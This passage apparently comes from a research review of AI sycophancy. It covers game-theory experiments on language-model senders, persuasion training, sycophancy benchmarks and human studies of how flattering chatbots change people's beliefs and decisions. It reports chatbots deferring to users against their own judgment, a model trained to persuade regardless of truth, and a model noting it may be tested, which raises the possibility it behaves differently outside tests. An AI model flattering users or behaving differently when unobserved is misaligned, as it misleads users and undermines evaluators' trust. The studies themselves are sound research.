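In a fourth version of the prompt, the researchers told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval, with the right boundaries, in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four models without a reasoning stage almost never did.

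None of the reasoning models used these intervals without the hint, although when asked which action would suit each player best, they got both right in 41 of 45 tests. As we would expect with this decoder, the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

A model can name the right intervals without working them out. As a control, the researchers suggested two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval anyway in 9% to 35% of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 tended to reply with bare labels such as "Interval 9", which fit the impossible number. It may have computed the partition when the hint was correct, or applied a formula to whatever number it received. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that the formula is standard and very likely in the training data.

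Their original analysis missed this ability because the decoder took only the first number in each message. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. At $b = 0.01$, GPT-5.5 had given the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the analysis found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. Decoding each type of message separately gave six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

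They found a second error in the procedure for counting intervals, which penalised extra intervals so heavily that it could never report more than two. They caught the decoder error by comparing the raw messages with the theoretical intervals, without any statistical fitting, and they now consider such a check essential for benchmarks that rely on a fitted decoder. How much a message appears to convey depends heavily on the reader. Another decoder, which represented messages by their general meaning and couldn't recover the value of a number, made the messages in the first three versions look like babbling, even though they revealed nearly all of the sender's information.

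### Human senders also reveal more than equilibrium predicts

People in laboratory versions of this game resemble the language models in two ways. Cai and Wang (2006), cited by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, found that senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the receiver's, but still more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, list three later experiments in which human senders also communicated more than the theory predicts.

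One possible explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2009) studied such explanations, known as level-$k$ models. A sender who expects the receiver to take messages literally adds $b$ to the truth, a sender who expects the receiver to subtract $b$ adds $2b$, and so on. The language models' reports match those of the first sender.

The causes may still differ. A person may dislike lying or worry about what the other player will think. A language model has learned from human writing and from training that often rewards honesty. In this experiment, its payoff was only a formula in the prompt, and nothing happened to it after it answered.

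### Models that gain from changing a reader's mind

A model may behave more strategically if its reward depends on how the reader reacts. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, one model, the sender, argues for a claim taken from debate websites and similar sources, and another, the receiver, chooses a stance. The sender's score rises as the receiver's stance moves toward the claim, whether or not the claim is true. The sender's persuasion gain is its score minus the score it would have earned if the receiver had kept to its prior.

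Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 achieved larger gains from prompting alone. The researchers then trained a small Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, using the gain as the reward. Its gains rose significantly, to a level they describe as comparable to that of large models, and the improvement carried over to other receivers. So training on a reader's reaction can change how even a small model communicates.

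These gains are hard to explain as cheap talk with a rational receiver. In the training set-up, the sender sees the state before it writes, can't commit, and is rewarded for the same reaction in every state. As we saw earlier, a receiver who knew this would ignore its bare assertions. The gains must come from something the cheap-talk model leaves out, such as arguments that the receiver can assess, or from a receiver that discounts too little. The second explanation is plausible because the sender can learn which messages work on the receiver, while the receiver stays fixed during training and so can't learn to discount them.

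Forty-five people assessed 149 transcripts to check whether the receiver behaved reasonably, and the results supported both the direction and the size of its changes in belief. But changes that each look reasonable can still add up to a bias. A rational receiver's posteriors must average to its prior if that prior is correct, so if the receiver's average belief in the claims rose from 40% to 55%, either its prior was wrong or it was too easily persuaded.

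### A bias in the prompt and a bias from training

The experiments with a written bias give little evidence about whether a chatbot flatters its users. In them, the model reads "$b = 0.12$" and treats the number as part of a task. If a model has learned to seek approval, training has already made agreeable answers more probable, so the bias can affect its replies even when the prompt mentions no bias or payoffs. This bias may also pull replies toward the user's stated opinion instead of upward by a fixed amount. A model could therefore report $\omega + b$ perfectly in the game and still flatter its users.

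Hasani Balyani and colleagues mention a study that comes closer. Condorelli and Furlan (2024) simulated agents that learned by playing the Crawford–Sobel game, and found that their messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew. An experiment on the trained bias of a chatbot would need at least four things:

- a state that the researchers know and the model can judge, such as essays in which they have planted a known number of errors;
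- several versions of one model, trained in the same way except for the weight $\lambda$ on approval;
- a reader whose estimate determines the reward, and who relearns how to interpret the marks as training proceeds;
- test prompts that mention neither a payoff nor a bias.

If the theory is right, the versions with more weight on approval should stop distinguishing between good essays while still distinguishing between bad ones. If training only teaches the model to add a constant, it should still distinguish between essays except near the top of the scale. The third requirement, that the reader changes her interpretation, is the easiest to overlook. Without it, training would reward the model for adding $b$, and there would be no reason to expect coarse grades.

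### Estimating the sycophancy rate from paired questions

We can estimate a chatbot's sycophancy rate without knowing how it became sycophantic. We vary the user's stated opinion, keep the evidence the same, and measure how much the answers change.

Take a set of contracts and ask about each one twice. In one version, the user says she thinks she can cancel for free, and in the other she says she thinks she can't. Let $j$ be the share of contracts for which the chatbot's own judgment is that she can. In the model from the section on single answers, the chatbot replies "you can" with these probabilities:

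$$\text{she says she can: } s + (1-s)j \qquad \text{she says she can't: } (1-s)j$$

The difference between the rates at which the chatbot says "you can" in the first and second cases is $s$. If those rates are 75% and 35%, then $s = 0.4$ and $j = 0.35/0.6$, or about 58%. The researchers can estimate $s$ and $j$ without knowing which contracts really allow free cancellation, but they would need to know this to estimate the accuracy $q$.

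A third version, in which the user gives no opinion, tests whether a single $s$ is good enough. If it is, the chatbot should answer "you can" about 58% of the time. If it did so 50% of the time instead, that would mean it agrees with the user in half of the cases where she thinks she can cancel and it would otherwise say she can't, but in only 30% of the cases where she thinks she can't and it would otherwise say she can.

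The difference is only a fair estimate of $s$ if the user's opinion isn't itself evidence that an impartial chatbot should use.

### Separating deference from fair updating

One way to deal with this problem is to compare the user's opinion with a third party's, as Atwell and colleagues do in BASIL. Their questions are about how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether it is acceptable in a given culture.

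They measure each change in log-odds. The shift when a third party's opinion is added roughly measures fair updating, and any extra shift when the user holds that opinion instead counts as sycophancy. The last column shows what the extra shift would do to a probability of 50%.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift for the user's | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |
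| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |

The further shift was statistically significant for every model, but its size depended on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. When they asked the smallest Llama model each question five times with some randomness, its further shift fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

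BASIL also tests whether sycophancy makes a model's beliefs less coherent. It elicits the model's prior for a claim and its estimates of how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior these estimates imply. Suppose this is 86%, but the model's stated posterior is 75%, rising to 82% once the user has given her opinion. The sycophantic shift has moved the model closer to the coherent answer, though for a bad reason.

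When models had already moved too far toward a claim, the user's support for the claim generally increased their error. When they hadn't moved far enough, the user's support generally reduced their error. For GPT-4o mini, the increase and the decrease were both 0.10, so a test that reported only the average change in error could miss the sycophancy. These models were also fairly incoherent before anyone expressed an opinion, with typical errors of about 0.2 to 0.45.

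Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model to give more coherent probabilities. Its shift in response to a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, while the additional shift when the opinion was the user's fell from 1.16 to 0.12. The total shift for a user's opinion fell by only a third. By the paper's definition, the model had become much less sycophantic, but a user's stated opinion would still have moved it a long way.

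### Grading deference in ordinary language

Chatbots seldom state a probability, and many flattering replies don't endorse the user's claim outright. If a user is sure that a deal will close and the chatbot has good reason to think it won't, "there is still hope" is a partial concession to the user. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures such concessions.

They start from 349 propositions in seven areas, including history, nutrition and politics, and use two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, to write 32 prompts about each one, with attitudes from sceptical to convinced. The same two models then act as judges. They read each prompt and each reply and estimate how probable its author seems to think the proposition is. The researchers discard a case if these two judges differ by more than 0.2, or if either thinks the prompt contains substantial new evidence.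 If $v$ is the probability the user seems to hold and $c$ the one the reply expresses, they fit for each proposition

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

and the Pander Score is the average $\beta$ multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that the user's attitude makes no difference on average. With a score of 28, a reply that would express 50% to a neutral user expresses about 65% to one who seems 90% sure, and 35% to one who seems 90% sure of the opposite.

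Botas and colleagues tested 18 models. These are their scores for eight developers' flagship models in August 2026. In conversational prompts the user asks a question, and in instructional prompts she assigns a task that takes the proposition for granted.

| Model | Conversational score | Instructional score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Inkling | 18 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
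| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models deferred more when given an instruction. Deferring can be harmless, for instance when somebody wants talking points for a debate, so the researchers kept only prompts where a good answer clearly depended on the truth. In one example, a doctor says a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A user who asks a chatbot to draft a cancellation letter may therefore get less warning about a fee than one who asks whether she has to pay it.

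A model can defer to users on some topics and still have an overall score near zero. Claude Fable 5 scored 17 on moral claims and 11 on paranormal ones, but −8 on contested social science, where it leaned slightly away from the user's view. These scores partly cancel out in its overall score of 1. A stubborn model would also score well, even if it ignored good evidence.

The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. The ranking changed little with other judges or a different selection of propositions. But every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on the conversational prompts that GPT-5.4 mini wrote than on those that Gemini 3 Flash wrote, a difference as large as many of the gaps between models.

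The Pander Score and $s$ describe different kinds of flattery, so the score isn't an estimate of $s$. A chatbot with $s = 0.2$ abandons its judgment completely in a fifth of cases, and the user can't tell which. The Pander Score describes a chatbot that shifts every reply by a fixed fraction of the user's apparent log-odds. If she knows the fraction, she can subtract the shift and lose no information. For example, if she sounds 90% sure and a chatbot with a score of 28 expresses 75% confidence, it would have expressed about 62% without the shift. In practice the fraction varies between topics, so her correction would be rough.

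### Why a test's rate is not the rate in ordinary conversation

Chandra and colleagues took their range of 50% to 70% from *SycEval*, the 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. That range describes older models and, as we saw earlier, includes far more than changes from a right answer to a wrong one. A test on the newest models wouldn't give us the $s$ of an ordinary conversation either, because the rate depends on what people ask.

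Suppose a chatbot flatters the user on 10% of questions where its own judgment is firm and on 70% of those where it is unsure. A test in which the chatbot is unsure about 80% of the questions would find a flattery rate of 58%. A user whose questions leave it unsure only 10% of the time would be flattered on 16% of them. If the chatbot's accuracy is 0.9 and she starts at even odds, relying on the test's rate would lead her to assign her claim a probability of 61% after a "yes", but her own rate would justify about 79%.

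Consumer chatbots may also differ from the models tested. Botas and colleagues accessed the models through the developers' APIs, without the system prompts, search tools or extra training that a consumer version may have. They tested only single replies in English.

Developers' own reports also require careful reading. In the system card, or accompanying report, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. A user would need an absolute rate of sycophancy, not a comparison, to work out how much to discount the model's agreement. Anthropic also notes a slight increase in excessively discouraging replies. If some of these are objections for show, the model's disagreement is weaker evidence too. Sonnet 5 also remarks more often than earlier models that it may be in a test, which raises the possibility that it behaves differently outside tests. OpenAI's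 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

Some tests deliberately measure behaviour outside everyday use. In an evaluation of user well-being, Anthropic had newer Claude models continue conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 36%. These figures measure recovery, which is harder than responding well from the start because a model tends to stay consistent with earlier replies that it treats as its own. Anthropic says they don't show how likely a model is to respond well from the start of a conversation.

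Tests that use longer conversations are closer to how people use chatbots than single questions are, but they make $s$ harder to estimate. In *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users with five political identities and three tones of voice, who discussed immigration, vaccines and elections with a chatbot. The simulated users argued for their views, cited facts where relevant and stopped once they thought the chatbot agreed or never would. The chatbot therefore received different arguments from different users, and conversations could end at different points. To estimate $s$ from such conversations, researchers would have to give every simulated user the same arguments and number of turns, and change only which side she says she is on.

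## Whether people discount a chatbot's agreement

Real users may take a chatbot's agreement at face value, like the naive user in the theory, or discount it, like the informed user. Unlike the receiver in standard models, they may also enjoy agreement whether or not it tells them anything.

Knowing what users would have thought without the chatbot helps to tell naive users from informed ones. Suppose a user starts at even odds and asks a chatbot with an accuracy of 0.9 and a sycophancy rate of 0.5. A "yes" raises her belief to 90% if she is naive and to 63% if she is informed, and a "no" lowers it to 10% in either case. Compared with no answer, a "yes" adds 40 points for a naive user but only 13 for an informed one. The gap between "yes" and "no" is wide for both, at 80 and 53 points, so experiments that compare an agreeable chatbot with a critical one can find strong effects even if people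 discount agreement correctly.

### Advice that pulled people back from their first leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions made with and without a chatbot conversation. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or estimating a tax bill. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first spent about three minutes discussing it with a chatbot, whose default opening message stated their leaning. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and in half of the conversations it had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

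Even without that instruction, the chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and in all 30 tasks it tended to agree rather than disagree and to flatter rather than criticise.

The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of participants who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, and was estimated to narrow it in 25 of the 30 tasks. With the extra instruction, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which isn't significantly different from zero.

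Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only six correctly predicted both that the chatbot would narrow the gap and that its sycophancy would work against the narrowing. The survey question used a slightly different measure for three yes-or-no tasks, and the gap narrowed by 0.13 on that measure.

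The participants moved back toward the middle, which neither the naive nor the informed user in the theory would do if her first leaning already made good use of what she knew. A sycophantic chatbot would push the naive user further in the direction she was leaning. The informed user would stay where she was on average, because her posteriors must average to her prior. The participants' movement therefore suggests that their first choices were too extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people move back because someone who leans one way has probably overlooked considerations on the other side and so learns more from hearing one.

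Their estimates support this explanation. The ordinary chatbot raised an estimated 40% of the listed considerations that favored a participant's leaning and 26% of those against it. With the extra instruction, it raised about 45% and 15%, so the instruction mainly removed opposing considerations. If we draw a straight line through the two conditions, a chatbot that raised both sides equally would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36, and one that gave more than 80% supporting considerations would have widened it. A line through only two points is weak evidence, but it suggests that ordinary sycophancy cancels more than a third of the correction that balanced advice would bring.

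Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that participants may have adjusted for the sycophancy, much as an employer discounts good grades from a school where everyone gets them. An informed user would reason this way, but the narrowing alone doesn't show that participants did. A naive user would also move back toward the middle if the considerations she had overlooked outweighed the flattery.

Participants' certainty is better evidence. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations and made participants 0.14 standard deviations more certain of their choices. The more sycophantic version made participants even more certain, although it reduced errors by less (a difference that wasn't always significant). Informed users should be less certain when advice is less informative, so this pattern fits naive updating.

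However, the participants didn't know that some conversations had the extra instruction, and the resulting chatbot was more sycophantic than any of the 54 other models the researchers tested. Even a user with accurate expectations of ordinary chatbots would therefore have trusted it too much.

A survey at the end of the experiment asked participants what drawbacks they saw in AI. The chatbot narrowed the gap about equally for those who named sycophancy as a major concern and for everyone else (p = 0.89), and the same was true of those who named flattery (p = 0.91). If those who named sycophancy had allowed for it, they should have discounted the supporting arguments more and moved further from their first leaning. The comparison is only a correlation, and some participants may have thought of the drawback only when they read the survey, but it gives no sign that people who know about sycophancy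 allow for it when they decide.

### More convinced and less willing to apologise

It seems harder for people to discount a chatbot's agreement about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or sided with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

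The table shows how ratings on seven-point scales differed between participants who got the sycophantic version and those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
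| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% of participants who got critical replies from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic replies.

These are large effects, but every comparison is between approval and disapproval, so we can't tell how much praise raised people's conviction and how much criticism lowered it. An informed user also responds strongly to criticism, because sycophancy doesn't weaken it as evidence. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral chatbot to isolate the effect of active affirmation. A comparison group that gets no reply avoids the problem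 of people reading neutral replies as approval.

The trust ratings are harder to reconcile with an informed user. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar questions. In the experiments on tone and on participants' own conflicts, they also rated the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% higher on moral trust, meaning belief in its integrity.

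Some of this could be rational. A user who doubts only a chatbot's competence should think it more competent when it confirms what she already believes, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of news readers. But if she doubts its honesty, agreement should make her trust its honesty less. Suppose she is 80% sure she is right, and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be impartial and right 90% of the time, or a sycophant that always agrees. An impartial chatbot would agree with her 74% of the time, so a "yes" should raise her probability that it is a sycophant from 50% to 57%. A "no" would show that it isn't a sycophant. If participants had considered this possibility, they should have trusted the critical chatbot's integrity more.

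In the experiment on stated sources, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the label didn't significantly change how far the reply moved their judgments. A Bayesian who thinks a source is less reliable should move less in response to it, but these participants reported less trust in the AI without measurably discounting its reply.

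The effects of sycophancy were stronger among participants who saw the adviser as more objective, and participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This fits users who would discount a biased adviser but don't recognise the bias. But the causation could also run the other way, since people may call an adviser objective because they have accepted its reply.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports the same misperception in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants wrongly saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, though they correctly saw disagreeable ones, which were designed to challenge them, as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones made them less so.

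### What accounts for the different results

The table lists the main differences in design and includes two more studies: *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026).

| Study | Task | Correct answer? | Main comparison | Result of sycophantic advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | In some tasks | No chat | Choices moved away from first leanings |
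| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Only a majority verdict, in imagined disputes | Critical AI | Stronger conviction, less willingness to repair |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political topics | No | Disagreeable AI | More extreme and certain attitudes |
| Bo and colleagues | Debugging machine-learning models | Yes | Less sycophantic AI | Fewer mistaken beliefs corrected |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy debates | No | An unmodified chatbot and one told to put accuracy first | No significant difference in how often opinions changed |

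The findings probably differ mostly because the studies made different comparisons. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their more sycophantic chatbot with the ordinary one, they too found that sycophancy kept people closer to their first leanings. Their result looks different because they also tested whether people would have done better with no chatbot, and mostly people would not have. According to their summary of the study by Rathje and colleagues, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and only models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes had one.

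Whether a task has a correct answer seems to matter less than one might expect. The narrowing was about the same whether tasks had a correct answer or were matters of preference, and whether or not they were moral. Sycophancy still did damage in the debugging task, which had correct solutions.

Differences in what the studies measured explain at most part of the difference in their results. Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, many of which affected participants' pay, whereas the experiments on conflicts and politics mainly measured what people said they believed or would do. But when Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how confident they were that the best choice lay on their own side, the ordinary chatbot didn't increase that confidence either.

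Tasks also differ in how much information the chatbot has that the user lacks. It can explain a tax schedule that has confused her, but its only information about her quarrel with her sister is what she has told it, so even an impartial chatbot's agreement would mostly repeat her own account. An informed user should therefore discount agreement more heavily in a personal conflict. Nobody has tested directly whether people do this.

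Several of the studies suggest that sycophancy affects beliefs mainly through the arguments a chatbot selects. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Rathje and colleagues traced the change in attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts. In the economic decisions, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted them least. Similarly, in the rule-discovery experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, true but selective examples raised people's confidence.

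### Users who enjoy being told they are right

Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personas. The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two others had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no added instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the model ended with the correct answer on 82% of questions as the objective persona, 60% with no added instructions and 9% as the strongly sycophantic persona.

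In one of two studies with human users, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the personas. On five-point scales, the objective persona averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified model. Participants also found it less respectful than any of the others. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective persona and 4% of those with the unmodified model, although the overall difference across personas narrowly missed significance after correction.

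Another 198 people used the personas for feedback on emails they had written. Those who used the objective persona added more words to their drafts than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between personas.

These participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers, because the policy questions had no agreed answer and the accuracy figures come from separate tests. The instructions also changed both the chatbot's tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't say which change users disliked.

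People don't seem to want ever more sycophancy, though, and may already be getting about as much agreement as they like. The two sycophantic personas scored no better than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in tests where 50% would be neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference for less sycophancy. Their participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a choice that had a small chance of taking effect. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 made a larger difference, raising the share who wanted the same chatbot again by about 5 points.

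We can add a taste for agreement to the receiver's payoff. Suppose a correct decision about the contract is worth 1 to the user and hearing "yes" is worth an extra $w$, whether or not it is true. She starts at even odds, the chatbot has an accuracy of 0.9, and she follows its answers. Her expected payoff is

$$(0.9 - 0.4s) + w(0.5 + 0.5s)$$

As the sycophancy rate $s$ rises, the first part falls because she makes more mistakes, and the second part rises because she hears "yes" more often. She prefers a sycophantic chatbot if $w$ is above 0.8. For a decision about a \$2,000 fee, the "yes" would have to be worth more than \$1,600 to her. When little depends on the answer, a little pleasure is enough. This could help explain why people who read about imaginary disputes or talked over old quarrels preferred the sycophantic version, while people making decisions for money slightly preferred the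 less sycophantic one.

A user who enjoys hearing agreement may still be informed, since she can enjoy the word "yes" and discount it correctly when she decides what to do. But if her pleasure comes from believing that she is right, and is proportional to her confidence, no chatbot whose rule for answering she knows can increase it on average, because her posteriors must average to her prior. She then has a motive not to think about the rule.

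In the political experiments, validation accounted for people's enjoyment and one-sided facts accounted for the change in their attitudes, which suggests that enjoyment and attitude change can occur separately. An MIT project that LaMontagne describes in *AI Sycophancy* similarly distinguishes "numerical" sycophancy, which moves an answer toward the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which only makes the answer more pleasant. The researchers plan to adjust the chatbot's answers in both ways and ask users how far they recognise its sycophancy.

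### Whether users notice, and what they do then

An informed user has to know that chatbots may flatter her and judge how much a particular one does. Bo and colleagues tested whether people could judge this when comparing two chatbots. They asked 24 relative beginners, all students, to fix faulty machine-learning programs with help from a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. With the highly sycophantic one, the students spent more time following unhelpful advice, performed worse and kept more of their misconceptions. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

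Only seven of the 24 noticed a difference related to sycophancy. Twelve noticed no difference, and five attributed the difference to things like formatting or the depth of the explanations. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions hadn't been open-ended enough.

Many of the students knew about sycophancy in general. Twelve described chatbots elsewhere that contradicted themselves to keep agreeing, but eight of the twelve hadn't recognised sycophancy in the experiment. This may partly explain why naming sycophancy as a drawback made no difference in the economic decisions. The study is small, and these were beginners who couldn't easily check the advice. One student said that wrong information is easy to spot only in a field you know well.

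A chatbot's tone is a poor guide to how far it will yield, though several students said that an upbeat, agreeable manner made them suspicious. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the mildly and strongly sycophantic personas both validated users in 94% of replies, but under pressure the mild one kept or reached the correct answer about five times as often. A user who judged the two by their warmth would discount both equally.

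*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers about 3,600 Reddit posts and 140,000 comments on ChatGPT. Some users had found better ways to detect sycophancy than judging the chatbot's tone. They submitted business ideas they knew to be bad, compared the answers with other sources, or asked the same question with a different slant to see whether the answer changed. These methods give evidence about the sycophancy rate itself. We can't infer from the posts how common these methods are, since people who write about sycophancy online have usually noticed it already.

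Once users noticed that the chatbot praised them habitually, some gave it new instructions, switched to a competitor or stopped using it for personal matters. One learned to skip the compliments, which is correct discounting if they never vary. Others discounted too much. One user had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT praised it. On learning that the praise was habitual, the user lost all motivation and abandoned the project.

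Still others were content with the flattery. Noshin and colleagues estimate from word lists that roughly 10% of discussions were positive about it and roughly 10% were negative. Some people said the validation helped them during isolation or mental illness. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who detected sycophancy became more sceptical, while others considered it acceptable or even desirable. Users who accept it for comfort may have a payoff that the standard receiver lacks. Those who also act on the praise as though it were impartial are naive as well.

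### Trust beyond what equilibrium allows

Well before chatbots, people trusted biased senders more than cheap-talk theory predicts. In Cai and Wang's laboratory experiments, human senders revealed more information, and receivers relied more on their messages, than equilibrium predicts.

Trusting a sender more than the equilibrium predicts isn't necessarily a mistake. With a bias of 0.12 in the essay game, a reader in the most informative equilibrium has an expected squared error of 0.035. If the sender instead just adds 0.12 to the true quality, as most of the language models did in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, a reader who takes every mark literally has a squared error of 0.014. She would do better still by subtracting 0.12, but reading literally beats the equilibrium until the sender inflates marks by about 0.19. To decide whether people trust a chatbot too much, we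 have to compare their trust with what the chatbot actually does. The certainty results in the economic decisions come closest to making that comparison.

People may also discount a sycophantic chatbot's criticism when they should discount its praise. Conlon and Schwardmann cite experiments by Eil and Rao (2011) and by Möbius and colleagues in which people sometimes gave more credence to good news than to bad. At $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$, a "yes" should multiply a user's odds by only 1.7, while a "no" should divide them by 9. A user who treated the two as equally strong, say by multiplying or dividing by 4, would overreact to praise and underreact to criticism. A student in the debugging study did something like this when the less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that a program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned its training examples too closely. The student dismissed the correction,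 left the fault in place and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because of the correction.

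## Getting more information out of a chatbot that seeks approval

A user who discounts flattery by the right amount is protected from being misled, but she still doesn't know what the chatbot would have said without it. If the sycophancy rate is 0.5, the accuracy is 0.9 and the user starts at even odds, one answer carries 0.17 bits of information, compared with 0.53 from an impartial chatbot. She can recover some of the difference by changing how she asks or by asking a second chatbot, and the chatbot's maker can help by changing what it rewards. The calculations below are our own and use the same sycophancy rate, accuracy and starting odds unless we say otherwise.

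### Keeping one's opinion out of the question

A chatbot can't agree with the user's opinion if it can't tell what that opinion is. If she asks "does this clause let a customer cancel without a fee?" without revealing which answer she hopes for, the chatbot can only report its own judgment, and its answer again carries the full 0.53 bits of information. She loses nothing by withholding her opinion, because she can combine it with the chatbot's answer afterwards.

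She loses information if she also leaves out facts. If she removes so much detail that the chatbot's accuracy drops to 0.7, a neutral answer carries only 0.12 bits, less than the flattering answer to her full story. The two answers carry the same amount of information when the neutral answer's accuracy is about 0.74. She should leave out her conclusion but keep the wording of the clause, the dates and anything else that bears on the answer.

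Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, turned 40 debatable yes-or-no questions into matching statements such as "I believe that…" and gave both forms to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replies to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since a question that expresses no opinion gives the chatbot little to agree with.

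Their test of rewriting statements as questions is more useful. On the study's scale, where lower is better, replies to statements scored 1.13 with no remedy and 0.51 when the researchers told the model not to be sycophantic. Replies scored 0.16 when the model first rewrote the statement as a question, and −0.55 when a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. But the questions had no settled answers, so we don't know whether the replies became more accurate.

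Asking a question doesn't help if the user reveals her opinion just before it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Writing "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement in all but one model, by an average of 24 points across all the models.

A user can't reliably prevent sycophantic agreement by changing her tone, either. In Parikh's tests, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?", although other studies have found that models agree more with confident users. Part of this gap may arise because "maybe" makes the claim weaker and so easier to accept. Compared with a neutral question, some recent models agree less often when the user adds "right?" but more often when she plainly states a preference. GPT-5.6-Luna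 agreed 28 points less often with "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on it".

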